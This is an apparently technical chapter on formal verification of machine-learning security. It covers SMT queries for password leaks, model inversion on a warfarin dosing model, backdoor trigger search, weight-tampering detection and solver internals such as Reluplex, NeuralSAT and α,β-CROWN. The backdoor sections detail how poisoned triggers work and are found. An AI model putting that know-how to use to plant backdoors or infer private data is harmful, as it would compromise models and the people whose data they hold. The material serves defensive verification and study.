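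If all 2ʰ strings are equally likely, the attacker makes somewhere between 0 and 2ʰ − 1 wrong guesses before the right one, and each of these numbers is equally likely. The average is

(0 + 1 + … + (2ʰ − 1)) / 2ʰ = (2ʰ − 1) / 2.

A guess that passes one bucket also tests the next, so the attacker's average number of wrong guesses is the sum of the averages for each bucket. For a 16-bit password, the attacker makes 8 wrong guesses on average with 16 buckets of one bit each, 30 with four buckets of four bits, and about 32,768 with a single bucket of 16 bits.

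### Privacy queries in which unsat means a leak

In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a model's output to infer private information about a person. Falaschi and colleagues cite earlier research on a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. An attacker who knew a patient's dose, age, race, height and weight could infer facts about the patient's genes. As in the earlier privacy example, the query searches for another value that fits the known facts. If the result is unsat, no other value fits and the attack succeeds.

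A made-up dosing rule shows how this works. Let g be the number of copies of a gene variant that a patient carries, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and suppose the model recommends a high dose when

age / 20 + 2g ≥ 6.

The attacker knows that a 60-year-old patient received a high dose and wants to confirm that g is 2. The query is age = 60, dose = high and g ≠ 2. At this age the rule requires 3 + 2g ≥ 6, which only g = 2 satisfies. The solver returns unsat, so the attacker has learned the patient's g.

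For an 80-year-old, the rule requires 4 + 2g ≥ 6, which g = 1 satisfies as well as g = 2. The answer is sat, so the attacker can't be sure that g is 2. If the attacker only wants to know whether the patient carries the variant at all, the query excludes both 1 and 2. The remaining value, 0, does not fit a high dose, so this query is unsat and the same dose reveals that the patient is a carrier.

A sat result means only that the attacker cannot be certain of g. If nearly all 80-year-olds on a high dose had g = 2, the attacker could still guess g correctly almost every time. Falaschi and colleagues leave out probabilities for simplicity, but note that researchers usually use them to describe model inversion.

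If the model formula allows outputs that the model never gives, an inversion query may make a leaking model look safe. The analyst should run the value the solver returns through the real model to check that the model gives the same output as the formula.

For real-valued inputs, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) uses two copies of the network. The solver searches for two permitted inputs that are more than δ apart and both give an output in the observed range. If the answer is unsat, all permitted inputs that fit the output are within δ of one another, so the output nearly identifies the input. A sat answer can be misleading, because the two inputs may differ only in a feature that needs no protection. Even adding a feature that has no effect on the output could turn unsat into sat. To check whether one attribute is safe, the analyst should measure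 the distance in that attribute alone.

Two copies of the network can also be used to test for non-interference, which requires that a secret input has no effect on the output. The copies share their public inputs but may have different secret ones, and the solver searches for a case where their outputs differ. Unsat again means that the network satisfies the requirement. Wurm considers the exact requirement too strict for trained networks. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the test, usually by a margin too small to matter. One remedy is to search only for outputs that differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

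### One trigger for every input

The poisoned digit images in the MLCheck experiment were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a model give the attacker's label whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs.

In an evasion query the solver may choose all the unknowns. But a backdoor attacker has to settle on one trigger that works on whatever image comes along:

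there is a trigger t such that, for every input x, f(x with t) = the target label.

The negation of this property still contains a "for all", because it requires an exception for every trigger. Negating it therefore doesn't give a query about whether a single exception exists, the way it did for the earlier "for all" properties.

If the analyst drops the words "for every input", the solver may return a trigger that works on only some files, as the small detector shows. Let the trigger be a fixed value v for x1, while x2 varies from file to file. A solver that can choose both v and x2 may return v = 0.5 and x2 = 0.3, which the detector misses. But the same v fails when x2 is 0.9, because the detector scores that file at 0.8 and flags it. When x2 is 1, the score is 2v, so a trigger that works for all files must be at most 0.25, and every value up to 0.25 does.

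The analyst can replace "every input" with a finite list of inputs, using one copy of the model for each and the same v in all of them. If the list contains two files, one with x2 = 0.3 and the other with x2 = 0.6, the solver may return v = 0.6. The analyst then fixes v at 0.6 and runs a separate query to find an exception, such as x2 = 0.9, adds it to the list, and searches for a new v. Once the list includes x2 = 1, any v the solver finds works on every file. On a large model this can take many rounds, and Wurm proved that finding triggers belongs to a higher complexity class than checking robustness.

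If the solver returns unsat for a finite list of inputs, no trigger works on every input, since such a trigger would also work on the list. A sat answer gives only a candidate trigger, which may fail on inputs outside the list.

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) looks for triggers with two existing neural network verifiers, nnenum and the SMT-based Marabou. The program picks an image, a position for a square patch and a target label. The verifier then searches for pixel values in the patch that make the network give the image that label. If it finds some, the program tries the patch on the other images in a test set. If too few of them get the target label, the program excludes those exact pixel values and runs the verifier again. This could go on for a very long time, since a greyscale patch of 3 × 3 pixels has 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, combinations of values.

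The experiment with handwritten digits used 16 images, and a patch had to work on at least one of them. In wider tests, four patches found in two small poisoned networks each had a success rate between 94.7% and 96.7% on the network they came from. On two larger networks with the same backdoor, the rates were between 39.9% and 81.1%. For a network that recognises traffic signs, nnenum took 5,108 seconds to find a patch. That patch worked on just over 30% of the images, and on 60% with a larger network.

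Sun and colleagues also found a patch for networks trained on clean data. It made one network label 57.3% of the images as "2" and a second network label 68.2% that way. A sat answer therefore shows that a trigger exists, but not that anyone planted it.

A verdict of "poisoning free" from their algorithm is less reliable. The algorithm returns "invalid" both when the verifier proves that no pixel values work (unsat) and when the search for a patch runs out of time (unknown). After enough "invalid" results, it declares the network free of poisoning, even if some of them came from timeouts.

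Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, encode the shared trigger in the formula. For each patch position, they write constraints for every image, using the same variables for the patch's pixels across all images, and join the constraints with "and". They replace the exact network with looser linear bounds and solve the constraints with optimisation software instead of an SMT solver. If there is no solution, there is no trigger for those images. If there is a solution, they test it on the real network and, if it fails, search for a working trigger by numerical optimisation.

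They tried this on 51 digit classifiers trained on clean data, with ten target labels each, for 510 tasks in total. For each task they took the first 100 test images and left out any that the network misclassified or already gave the target label. In 455 tasks they proved that no 3 × 3 patch works on all the remaining images. These proofs do not rule out a trigger that sometimes fails, as real triggers do. A trigger that works on 90% of images would almost certainly fail on at least one of 100.

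To cover imperfect triggers, Pham and Sun repeat the check on many small random sets of images. A trigger that works on 90% of images works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If such a trigger exists, at most about 41% of these sets can be free of triggers. When the checks prove that a clearly larger share is free, Pham and Sun conclude that no such trigger exists, although this conclusion is statistical and not itself a proof. For one small network and the target label 0, they needed 95 sets with permitted error rates of 1%.

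The proofs cover only triggers that use the same patch in the same position on every image. A proof for a square patch also covers any smaller shape that fits inside it, and a pattern blended into the image at a known strength still gives linear constraints. If the backdoor affects only pictures of one person, the analyst has to restrict the query to those pictures. Triggers that vary with the image, such as a realistic reflection, are much harder to express as constraints.

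The query should also limit the trigger to pixel values that can occur. Wurm gives a tiny network with a one-pixel patch where neither 0 nor 1 works as a trigger but ½ does. If the pixel can only be black or white, a solver that treats it as a real number will report a trigger that nobody can use.

### Altered weights

Some attackers change the stored model, for example by flipping bits in its memory. The analyst can search for altered weights within a permitted range and an input for which the altered network gives a dangerous output. This query needs no "for all", but it multiplies unknown weights by unknown signals. In the small detector, 2 · h1 becomes w · h1 with both w and h1 unknown, so the query is no longer in linear real arithmetic. Wurm proved that this makes the problem much harder even for networks without ReLUs, and that restricting the attacker to very small changes does not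 help. A convolutional layer uses the same stored weight in many places, so the formula should use one variable for it throughout.

Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, consider a defender who has uploaded a network to a cloud service and can then only send it inputs and see the results. The defender wants a test input that would reveal any tampering:

there is an input x such that, for every altered network N′, N′(x) differs from N(x).

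For the small detector, no single input can do this. Suppose the attacker can alter the two weights in the score 2 · h1 + h2. The file (0.9, 0.6) has h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.3, so its score is 1.3. If the attacker changes the weights to 1.7 and 1.5, the score is still 0.85 + 0.45 = 1.3. The attacker can find changes that cancel out like this for any single file. Two test files are enough if the defender can see exact scores. The file (1, 0) has h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, so it reveals any change to the second weight. If that weight is intact, (0.9, 0.6) reveals any change to the first.

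Docena and colleagues avoided quantifying over every altered network by describing one typical attack, in which the attacker changes weights to plant a backdoor. They assumed that the attack raises 30% of the weights leading to the output by between 0.05 and 0.25 and lowers the others or leaves them unchanged. They then used Z3 to search for a modified picture of a speed limit sign that the original network would still recognise, but for which the altered weights would raise the "stop sign" score, before the final sigmoid, by at least 1. A sat result helps the defender because the solution is the test image.

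The network had 60 ReLUs and distinguished speed limit signs from stop signs in 14 × 14 pixel pictures. Z3 found a test image in 71 seconds. A real attack of this kind changed the predicted probability for that image by 7.44 percentage points. Storing the original weights at a different precision changed it by less than 0.001 points, so a limit of one point easily separated the attack from rounding. Four of six networks were too large for this direct approach. A method that first tried the ReLU settings most common in the training data worked for five, but not for the largest, which had 180 ReLUs. Even if the output for the test image hasn't changed, the attacker may have altered the network in some other way.

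### Checking the query itself

A solver cannot check whether a query describes the attack the analyst has in mind. The analyst can catch many mistakes by running altered versions of the query that have known answers.

One such version gives the attacker no power. If the malware cannot shift the blood pressure reading, B equals R and the solver should return unsat. Without the condition R > 130, the missed-alarm query is still satisfiable, for example at R = 100, which shows that a constraint is missing. The false-alarm query with the one-way implication also stays satisfiable.

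After an unsat answer, the analyst should remove the attacker's goal and run the query again. The remaining constraints should describe situations that can happen, so the solver should return sat. If it returns unsat, the constraints contradict one another, and the first answer does not show that the system is secure. For example, an analyst might enter a malicious file's 180 imports as x1 = 180, although the detector's encoding keeps x1 between 0 and 1. The solver would then return unsat for every attack on that file.

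In an inversion query, the same kind of mistake looks like a leak. Under the dosing rule above, a 20-year-old cannot receive a high dose, because 1 + 2g is at most 5. If the analyst enters a 20-year-old with a high dose, the query is unsat for every value of g the attacker wants to confirm, so it appears to prove that g is 0, 1 and 2 at once. Wurm notes a similar problem with the two-copy query. If no permitted input gives the observed output, the solver cannot find two that do, so the answer is unsat even though nothing has leaked.

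Even consistent constraints can exclude a real attack. To test for this, the analyst can fix the input to the values of a known attack and check that the solver returns sat. For instance, with a perturbation bound of 0.3, the input (0.6, 0.4) is known to evade the small detector. If adding x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4 to the query gives unsat, the model formula, the attacker's range or the goal contains a mistake.

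When there is no known attack, the analyst can plant one. Pham and Sun trained 45 networks on data in which 20% of the images carried a white 3 × 3 square and a false label. The backdoor worked well in 33 of the networks, and their tool recovered the exact square in all 33. However, they gave the tool only images on which they had already seen the square work. The result confirms that their constraints allow the planted trigger, but the tool might not have found it using an ordinary set of images, because the trigger would have failed on some of them.

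## How the solver reaches an answer

Most security queries allow infinitely many inputs, so a solver cannot try them one by one. But each ReLU in a ReLU network is either on or off, so there are only finitely many on/off patterns, and within each pattern the network is a linear function. A solver can therefore use linear arithmetic to check all the inputs that produce a given pattern together. The number of patterns can double with each extra ReLU, so a useful solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one individually.

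### The Boolean search and the theory solver

Z3 and most other SMT solvers use a scheme called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed a search method for Boolean formulas in the early 1960s, and T stands for "theory". As Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) explain in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the scheme alternates between two programs. A Boolean search treats each arithmetic condition as a true-or-false variable and looks for values that satisfy the formula. A theory solver then checks whether any real numbers meet all the conditions the search has chosen.

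For the earlier query x + y ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2, the Boolean search starts by making all three conditions, A, B and C, true. The theory solver finds that they contradict one another, so the solver adds the *clause* "not A, or not B, or not C" to the formula. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or". The Boolean search can no longer satisfy the formula, so the answer is unsat.

On larger formulas the Boolean search mixes guesses with forced steps. If only one condition in a clause can still be true, the search has to make it true. Duong and colleagues give an example with these four clauses:

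- not v1, or v2
- not v2, or v4
- not v1, or v3, or v5
- not v3, or not v4

Suppose the solver made v5 false at its third guess and v1 true at its sixth. The top two clauses force v2 and v4 to be true, and the next one then forces v3 to be true, which makes the last clause false. This conflict depends only on the third and sixth guesses, so the solver learns the clause "not v1, or v5" and takes back guesses four to six. Since v5 is still false, the new clause immediately forces v1 to be false.

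A simpler search would only reverse the sixth guess, and it might then run into the same conflict again for every other choice at guesses four and five. A learned clause prevents this, and it never changes the answer because it follows from the formula. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls clause learning a key idea in modern SAT and SMT solvers.

### Checking linear constraints with simplex

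For linear real arithmetic, the theory solver usually uses the simplex method. Simplex gives every sum its own variable and writes the constraints as lower and upper limits on single variables. It starts with every variable at zero, which satisfies the equations that define the sums but may break some limits, and then repairs the broken limits one at a time.

In the query above, let s = x + y, so that the limits are s ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2. Simplex raises x to 2 and then y to 2, which makes s equal to 4. To bring s back to 3, it would have to lower x or y, but both are already at their lowest permitted values, so the constraints are unsatisfiable. The solver builds its new clause from the three conflicting limits, A, B and C.

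A repair often requires rewriting an equation. Suppose the constraints are x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2. With s = x + y, the first constraint becomes s ≥ 3. All three variables start at 0, so s is too small. Simplex rewrites the equation as x = s − y so that it can set s directly, and raises s to 3. Now x is 3, which is too large. Simplex rewrites the equation again as y = s − x and lowers x to 2, which makes y equal to 1. Every constraint now holds, so the answer is sat.

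Simplex can only handle constraints joined by "and", but each ReLU contains an "or". A solver can get around this by letting the Boolean search choose whether each ReLU is on or off, then running simplex on the result. Katz and colleagues tested general-purpose solvers this way on eight simple satisfiable queries about two of the collision-avoidance networks. With four hours for each query, Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Their own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight. They attribute the difference partly to the other solvers not supporting ReLUs directly, and partly to those solvers using exact arithmetic, which is slower than the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex.

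### Postponing the case splits

Reluplex treats a ReLU much as simplex treats a limit, as something that it may break for a while and repair later. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and lets the two disagree during the search. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network:

- a1 = x and a2 = −x
- h1 = max(0, a1) and h2 = max(0, a2)
- y = h1 + h2

The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with everything at zero and proceeds as follows:

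1. The output y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep y = h1 + h2 true, it also raises h1 to 0.5.
2. Now h1 is 0.5 although its input a1 is 0, which breaks the ReLU. Reluplex raises a1 to 0.5.
3. Since a1 = x, it raises x to 0.5 as well, which makes a2 equal to −0.5.
4. The other ReLU needs no repair, because h2 is 0 and max(0, −0.5) is also 0. The answer is sat, with x = 0.5.

Reluplex can answer some queries without considering the on and off cases of a ReLU separately. On harder queries, repairing one ReLU can break another, and the repairs might never end. Reluplex therefore makes a case split once it has tried to repair the same ReLU five times. It first tries to solve the query with that ReLU on and, if it finds no solution, tries again with it off.

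Reluplex also tightens the limits on variables as it searches. If it finds that a ReLU's input must be positive, that ReLU is on in every remaining solution and needs no split. In the collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. The maximum number of nested splits, averaged over the networks they tested, ranged from 21 to 69 depending on the property. Proving one property for 41 of the networks still took about 1.5 million splits.

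*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks. Reluplex's main successor is Marabou, which adds stronger ways of computing bounds and can divide the input region into smaller regions that it solves separately. Dividing the input works best when there are few features. Halving the range of every feature gives 32 regions for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ regions for a 28 × 28 pixel image.

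### Solving the small detector

Bounds alone can sometimes answer a query. For example, suppose the small detector is again given the file (0.9, 0.6), and the attacker succeeds if the score y is at most 0.5.

With ε = 0.1, x1 lies between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between 0.5 and 0.7. The input to the first ReLU, x1 + x2 − 1, is therefore between 0.3 and 0.7, and the input to the second, x1 − x2, is between 0.1 and 0.5. Both inputs are always positive, so both ReLUs stay on and the score is

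y = 2(x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) = 3·x1 + x2 − 2.

With x1 and x2 as small as possible, this gives the same lowest score as before, 0.9, and the solver returns unsat without any case splits.

With ε = 0.18, x1 can fall to 0.72 and x2 can lie anywhere between 0.42 and 0.78. The first ReLU still stays on, because its input is at least 0.14. The input to the second now ranges from −0.06 to 0.58, so that ReLU can be on or off. If the solver keeps only the lowest and highest value of each unit, it knows that h1 ≥ 0.14 and h2 ≥ 0, which gives

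y ≥ 2 · 0.14 + 0 = 0.28.

This bound does not show whether an attack exists, since an attack needs a score of at most 0.5 and the bound allows scores that low. The bound is loose because it combines h1 = 0.14 with h2 = 0, and these values cannot occur together. The only point where h1 equals 0.14 is (0.72, 0.42), where h2 is 0.3.

The solver can do better by keeping h2 tied to the features. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so h2 ≥ x1 − x2. Substituting this into the score gives

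y ≥ 2(x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) = 3·x1 + x2 − 2 ≥ 3 · 0.72 + 0.42 − 2 = 0.58.

The answer is unsat, again without a split.

Replacing a ReLU with straight-line bounds is a *linear relaxation*. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe the usual version. Suppose a ReLU's input a lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u. Then, for any α between 0 and 1,

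α · a ≤ max(0, a) ≤ u(a − ℓ) / (u − ℓ).

The solver can choose α to suit the query. In the detector, the bound is 0.28 + 0.3α, so it rises from a weak 0.28 at α = 0 to 0.58 at α = 1. Any α above about 0.73 is enough to prove that no attack exists.

With ε = 0.2, x1 can fall to 0.7 and x2 to 0.4. The same relaxation gives y ≥ 3 · 0.7 + 0.4 − 2 = 0.5, which does not exclude a score of exactly 0.5. The solver now splits on the second ReLU:

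- **Off:** x1 ≤ x2, so both features are at least 0.7. Since h2 = 0, the score is 2(x1 + x2 − 1), which is at least 0.8. This branch is unsat.
- **On:** x1 > x2, so the score is 3·x1 + x2 − 2. At (0.7, 0.4) it equals 0.5, and the detector doesn't flag the file. This branch is sat.

The whole query is therefore sat, and (0.7, 0.4) is the attack. A solver could also have found this attack without splitting, by running the detector on the point where the relaxed bound is lowest.

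Relaxing one ReLU at a time limits how tight the bounds can be, whatever the value of α. Suppose s and t lie between −1 and 1, and a network adds max(0, s + t) and max(0, s − t). The true maximum of this sum is 2. Each ReLU's input lies between −2 and 2, so the upper lines are (s + t + 2)/2 and (s − t + 2)/2. They add up to s + 2, which can reach 3. These bounds therefore cannot settle whether the sum can reach 2.5, but a joint bound of 2 on the sum of the two ReLUs shows that it cannot.

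Joint bounds take more time to compute, so Shmuel and Katz use them only for a few ReLUs, chosen with the same rules that verifiers use to decide where to split. They added this method to Marabou and tested it on digit classifiers. The new version solved 49% more queries than the basic version and reduced the running time by 17%.

### Branch and bound

The verifier answered the detector's last query using *branch and bound*. It computes bounds, and if they don't settle the query, it splits a ReLU and computes new bounds in each branch. It drops a branch when the bounds rule out a failure and stops when it finds a real failure. α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest neural network verifiers, works this way.

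Duong and colleagues built a verifier, NeuralSAT, that combines this use of bounds with the clause learning of an SMT solver. Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable that is true when the ReLU is on. After each guess, the theory solver runs linear programming and then computes bounds for the whole network. Here is one of their examples, with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2:

- p = max(0, 1 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2)
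- q = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- z = q − p − 1

The query asks whether z can be greater than 0. NeuralSAT solves it in four rounds:

1. Before any guess, the bounds give z ≤ 1, so the query is still open. NeuralSAT guesses that q is off.
2. With q off, z is at most −1, which contradicts z > 0. NeuralSAT learns that q must be on and takes back its guess.
3. With q on, x1 + x2 must be greater than 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be positive, so the input to p is greater than 0.5. NeuralSAT concludes that p is on without having to guess. The bound on z is now 0.5, which is still not low enough.
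4. With both ReLUs on, z = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. This is another contradiction, and there are no guesses left to take back, so the answer is unsat.

In a network this small, learning that q must be on only sends the solver to the other branch. Learned clauses help more when the same conflict could arise in many branches. Suppose a search fails with ReLUs 1, 2 and 3 all on, and the solver finds that ReLU 2 did not contribute to the conflict. It learns that ReLUs 1 and 3 cannot both be on. When it later tries ReLU 1 on and ReLU 2 off, it can switch ReLU 3 off without computing any bounds. A plain branch-and-bound verifier would have to check separately whether ReLU 3 could be on.

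NeuralSAT also restarts its search when it seems to be stuck. It discards its guesses but keeps the learned clauses, so the new search can avoid conflicts it has already found. On 60 difficult image-classification queries, it solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of clause learning by itself.

In the largest network Duong and colleagues tested, which had 62,464 neurons, the average learned clause involved 16 ReLUs. They point out that such a clause can rule out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns. This is only one in every 65,536 patterns, so the solver still depends on bounds to remove most of the others.

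NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN share most of their methods. Both try ordinary attack algorithms first, then split ReLUs and use linear relaxations. They differ mainly in what they do after a branch fails. NeuralSAT looks for the guesses responsible and records them as a clause. The version of α,β-CROWN that Duong and colleagues tested closed the branch and moved on. This makes the branches independent, so a verifier can easily work on many at once.

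Clause learning did not give NeuralSAT an overall advantage. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 of the difficult queries, two more than NeuralSAT, while another branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB, solved 47. The comparison somewhat favored α,β-CROWN, because its developers had tuned about ten settings for each set of benchmarks and Duong and colleagues had tuned none. But it shows that a verifier with good bounds can do very well without learning clauses. Later work has continued to combine the two approaches. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), for example, adapts NeuralSAT's search for a new verifier, VeriStable.

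### Reusing conflicts between queries

Analysts often run many similar queries on the same network. To find the largest ε at which an input is safe, for instance, they can try one value, then a smaller one if the solver finds an attack or a larger one if it doesn't. Verifiers have usually started each query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed Marabou so that it reuses the conflicts it finds in later queries.

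A conflict remains valid only if the new query is at least as strict as the old one. In the small detector, the solver found no attack at ε = 0.2 with the second ReLU off. Every file within 0.19 of the original is also within 0.2, so no such attack exists at ε = 0.19 either. The solver can therefore assume the ReLU is on. The score is then at least 3 · 0.71 + 0.41 − 2 = 0.54, so the query is unsat.

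Reusing the same conflict at ε = 0.3 would give a wrong answer, because the attacker can then reach (0.6, 0.6), where the second ReLU is off and the score is only 0.4. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore let a query inherit conflicts only from queries with a larger ε, even though the search for the safe limit both raises and lowers ε.

At each branch, the modified version of Marabou first computes bounds in the usual way. It then passes the current choices to a SAT solver that holds all the inherited conflicts. If the SAT solver finds that the choices are impossible, Marabou drops the branch. The SAT solver may also find that some other ReLU has to be on or off.

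They tested this by looking for the largest safe ε for 1,000 images of handwritten digits, to within 0.001. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. With reuse, Marabou found the limit for 185 images before running out of time, compared with 160 without it. It recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts removed a branch or fixed a ReLU only about eight times. A few uses can evidently save a lot of work, perhaps because removing a branch early also removes everything below it.

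The gain was larger for queries about a controller for docking spacecraft. When Marabou could not solve one of these in time, it divided the input region in half and tried each half. The query for each half is stricter than the original, so it can reuse all the conflicts that Marabou found before giving up. Reusing them cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Reuse helped much less in searches for small sets of features that were enough to determine a network's decision about a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse, and for those the final sets were about 0.5% smaller on average.

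### Why verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete

None of these techniques guarantees a quick answer. Katz and colleagues prove NP-completeness by turning 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a query about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with at most three conditions each, where each condition is a Boolean variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether all the clauses can be true at once.

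The network has one input for each Boolean variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not p" as 1 − p. For a clause with conditions q1, q2 and q3, it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

This equals 1 if at least one condition is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU keeps the result at 1 even when several conditions are true. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the solver must determine whether the total can be n, which is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

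The inputs still have to be 0 or 1, and a query in linear real arithmetic would normally allow everything in between. Take these four clauses:

- p or q
- p or not q
- not p or q
- not p or not q

Exactly one clause is false for any truth values of p and q, so the total is 3. But if p and q are both 0.5, the two conditions in each clause add up to 1, so every clause counts as true and the total is 4.

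Katz and colleagues add a test to exclude such values, but the expression they give is 0 when an input is 0.5, which their test allows. The proof is easy to repair. For each input x between 0 and 1, the network can compute

x − max(0, 2x − 1).

The result rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. If the query requires the result to be 0, x has to be exactly 0 or 1.

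A method that quickly verifies every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, the method would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. ReLU verification is in NP too, because once the on or off state of each ReLU is given, only linear constraints remain. A computer can check those in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the query's size.

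NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. For example, in the detector at ε = 0.1, the bounds fixed both ReLUs immediately.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone does not show that the hardest queries take exponential time. Researchers usually based that claim on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that researchers already knew how to beat exhaustive search. An algorithm from 1985 replaces the 2 in 2ⁿ with the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables, this reduces roughly 10³⁰ combinations to 8 × 10²⁰, but the time still grows exponentially.

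The proof above extends the hypothesis to ReLU networks. The network in the proof needs only one ReLU for each clause and one for each variable, so a verifier that always took much less than exponential time could solve 3-SAT equally fast.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. For example, if the exponent were the square root of n, it would fall from 10,000 to 100 for a problem with 10,000 variables, though the exponent in Anthropic's result is different. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and the proof has been formalised in the proof checker Lean.

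ReLU verification is still NP-complete, because the reduction from 3-SAT does not depend on the hypothesis. No one knows whether 3-SAT or ReLU verification can be solved in polynomial time. But the usual argument that verification must take exponential time in the worst case no longer holds.

The refutation does not provide a faster verifier either. To use a 3-SAT algorithm on a network, an analyst would have to translate the network's arithmetic into Boolean clauses, which can take far more variables than the network has ReLUs. Each collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs but 13,305 weights and biases. If a network with n ReLUs became a formula with n² variables, the exponent in the algorithm's running time could grow more slowly than n² and still be larger than n, so trying every pattern of ReLUs might be faster.

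The new algorithms may also have no advantage on formulas of any realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store a formula large enough to benefit.

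## When the solver cannot decide

Some of the more complicated theories are undecidable, so Falaschi and colleagues accept that their method may be incomplete, as long as the solver warns the analyst when it cannot settle a query. They add that a solver can postpone a constraint it cannot handle until the rest of the query makes it easier. For example, w · h ≥ 6 is non-linear while both values are unknown, but if other constraints force w to be 3, it simplifies to h ≥ 2.

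Most of the paper's examples are decidable. The formulas for decision trees, linear support vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and the health monitor all stay within linear real arithmetic, which is decidable, and the password checker has only finitely many cases. A solver can still run out of time on these examples, but it would eventually produce an answer given more time or a faster computer. Undecidability matters only for richer models, and even there it affects fewer queries than one might expect.

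### A hard class can contain easy queries

Undecidability is a property of a class of formulas. It means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every formula in the class, but an algorithm may still settle a great many of them. Take equations of the form

x³ + y³ + z³ = k,

where x, y and z are whole numbers, positive or negative. They belong to non-linear integer arithmetic, which is undecidable. For k = 3, a solver finds x = y = z = 1 immediately. For k = 4 there is a short proof that no solution exists: a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three of these add up to a number with remainder 4. For k = 42, mathematicians searched for decades before they found a solution in 2019, and its numbers have 17 digits.

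A solver working on k = 42 in 2018 would have kept running, and nobody watching could have told whether it was about to succeed or would run forever. In practice, a solver that stops and reports unknown has usually reached a time limit set by the analyst.

When a solver reaches its time limit without an answer, it reports a time-out, so we at least know that it failed to decide. But a program that uses the solver's result may discard that warning. The backdoor search by Sun and colleagues did this by treating time-outs like proofs.

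### Which theories are decidable

The theory that a query needs depends on the model and on what the attacker can change.

| Theory | Where it is needed | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic | Decision trees and their sums, linear support vector machines, nearest neighbours, ReLU networks | Yes |
| Bit-vectors and floating-point numbers | Quantised networks, and any network exactly as a processor runs it | Yes, because there are finitely many values |
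| Non-linear real arithmetic | Support vector machines with polynomial boundaries, attacks that alter weights | Yes, but at very high cost |
| Real arithmetic with the exponential function | Sigmoid, tanh or softmax inside a network | Not known; yes if an unproved conjecture about exponentials is true |
| Real arithmetic with sine | Models that compute with angles of any size | No |
| Non-linear integer arithmetic | Products of unknown counts that have no upper limit | No |
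| "For all" combined with uninterpreted functions | Components that the analyst can describe only by general rules | No |

An *uninterpreted function* is a function that the theory does not define. An analyst could use one to represent a risk score bought from another company, adding only the rule that a larger debt never lowers the score. Solvers can decide formulas with such functions if the formulas contain no "for all", but the debt rule needs one because it covers every pair of debts.

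For linear real arithmetic, Bollig proves decidability by writing each real number as an infinite string of binary digits. For each sum and comparison in the formula, he builds a machine with finitely many states that reads these strings and accepts them if the sum or comparison is correct. "And" and "or" combine machines, "not" swaps what a machine accepts and rejects, and "there exists" removes a variable's string from the input. "For all" is rewritten as "there is no exception". At the end no strings are left, and a simple check shows whether the final machine accepts anything. The query for one trigger that works on every input is therefore decidable for ReLU networks, although the machines can grow exponentially each time the proof removes a variable and then applies "not" to the result.

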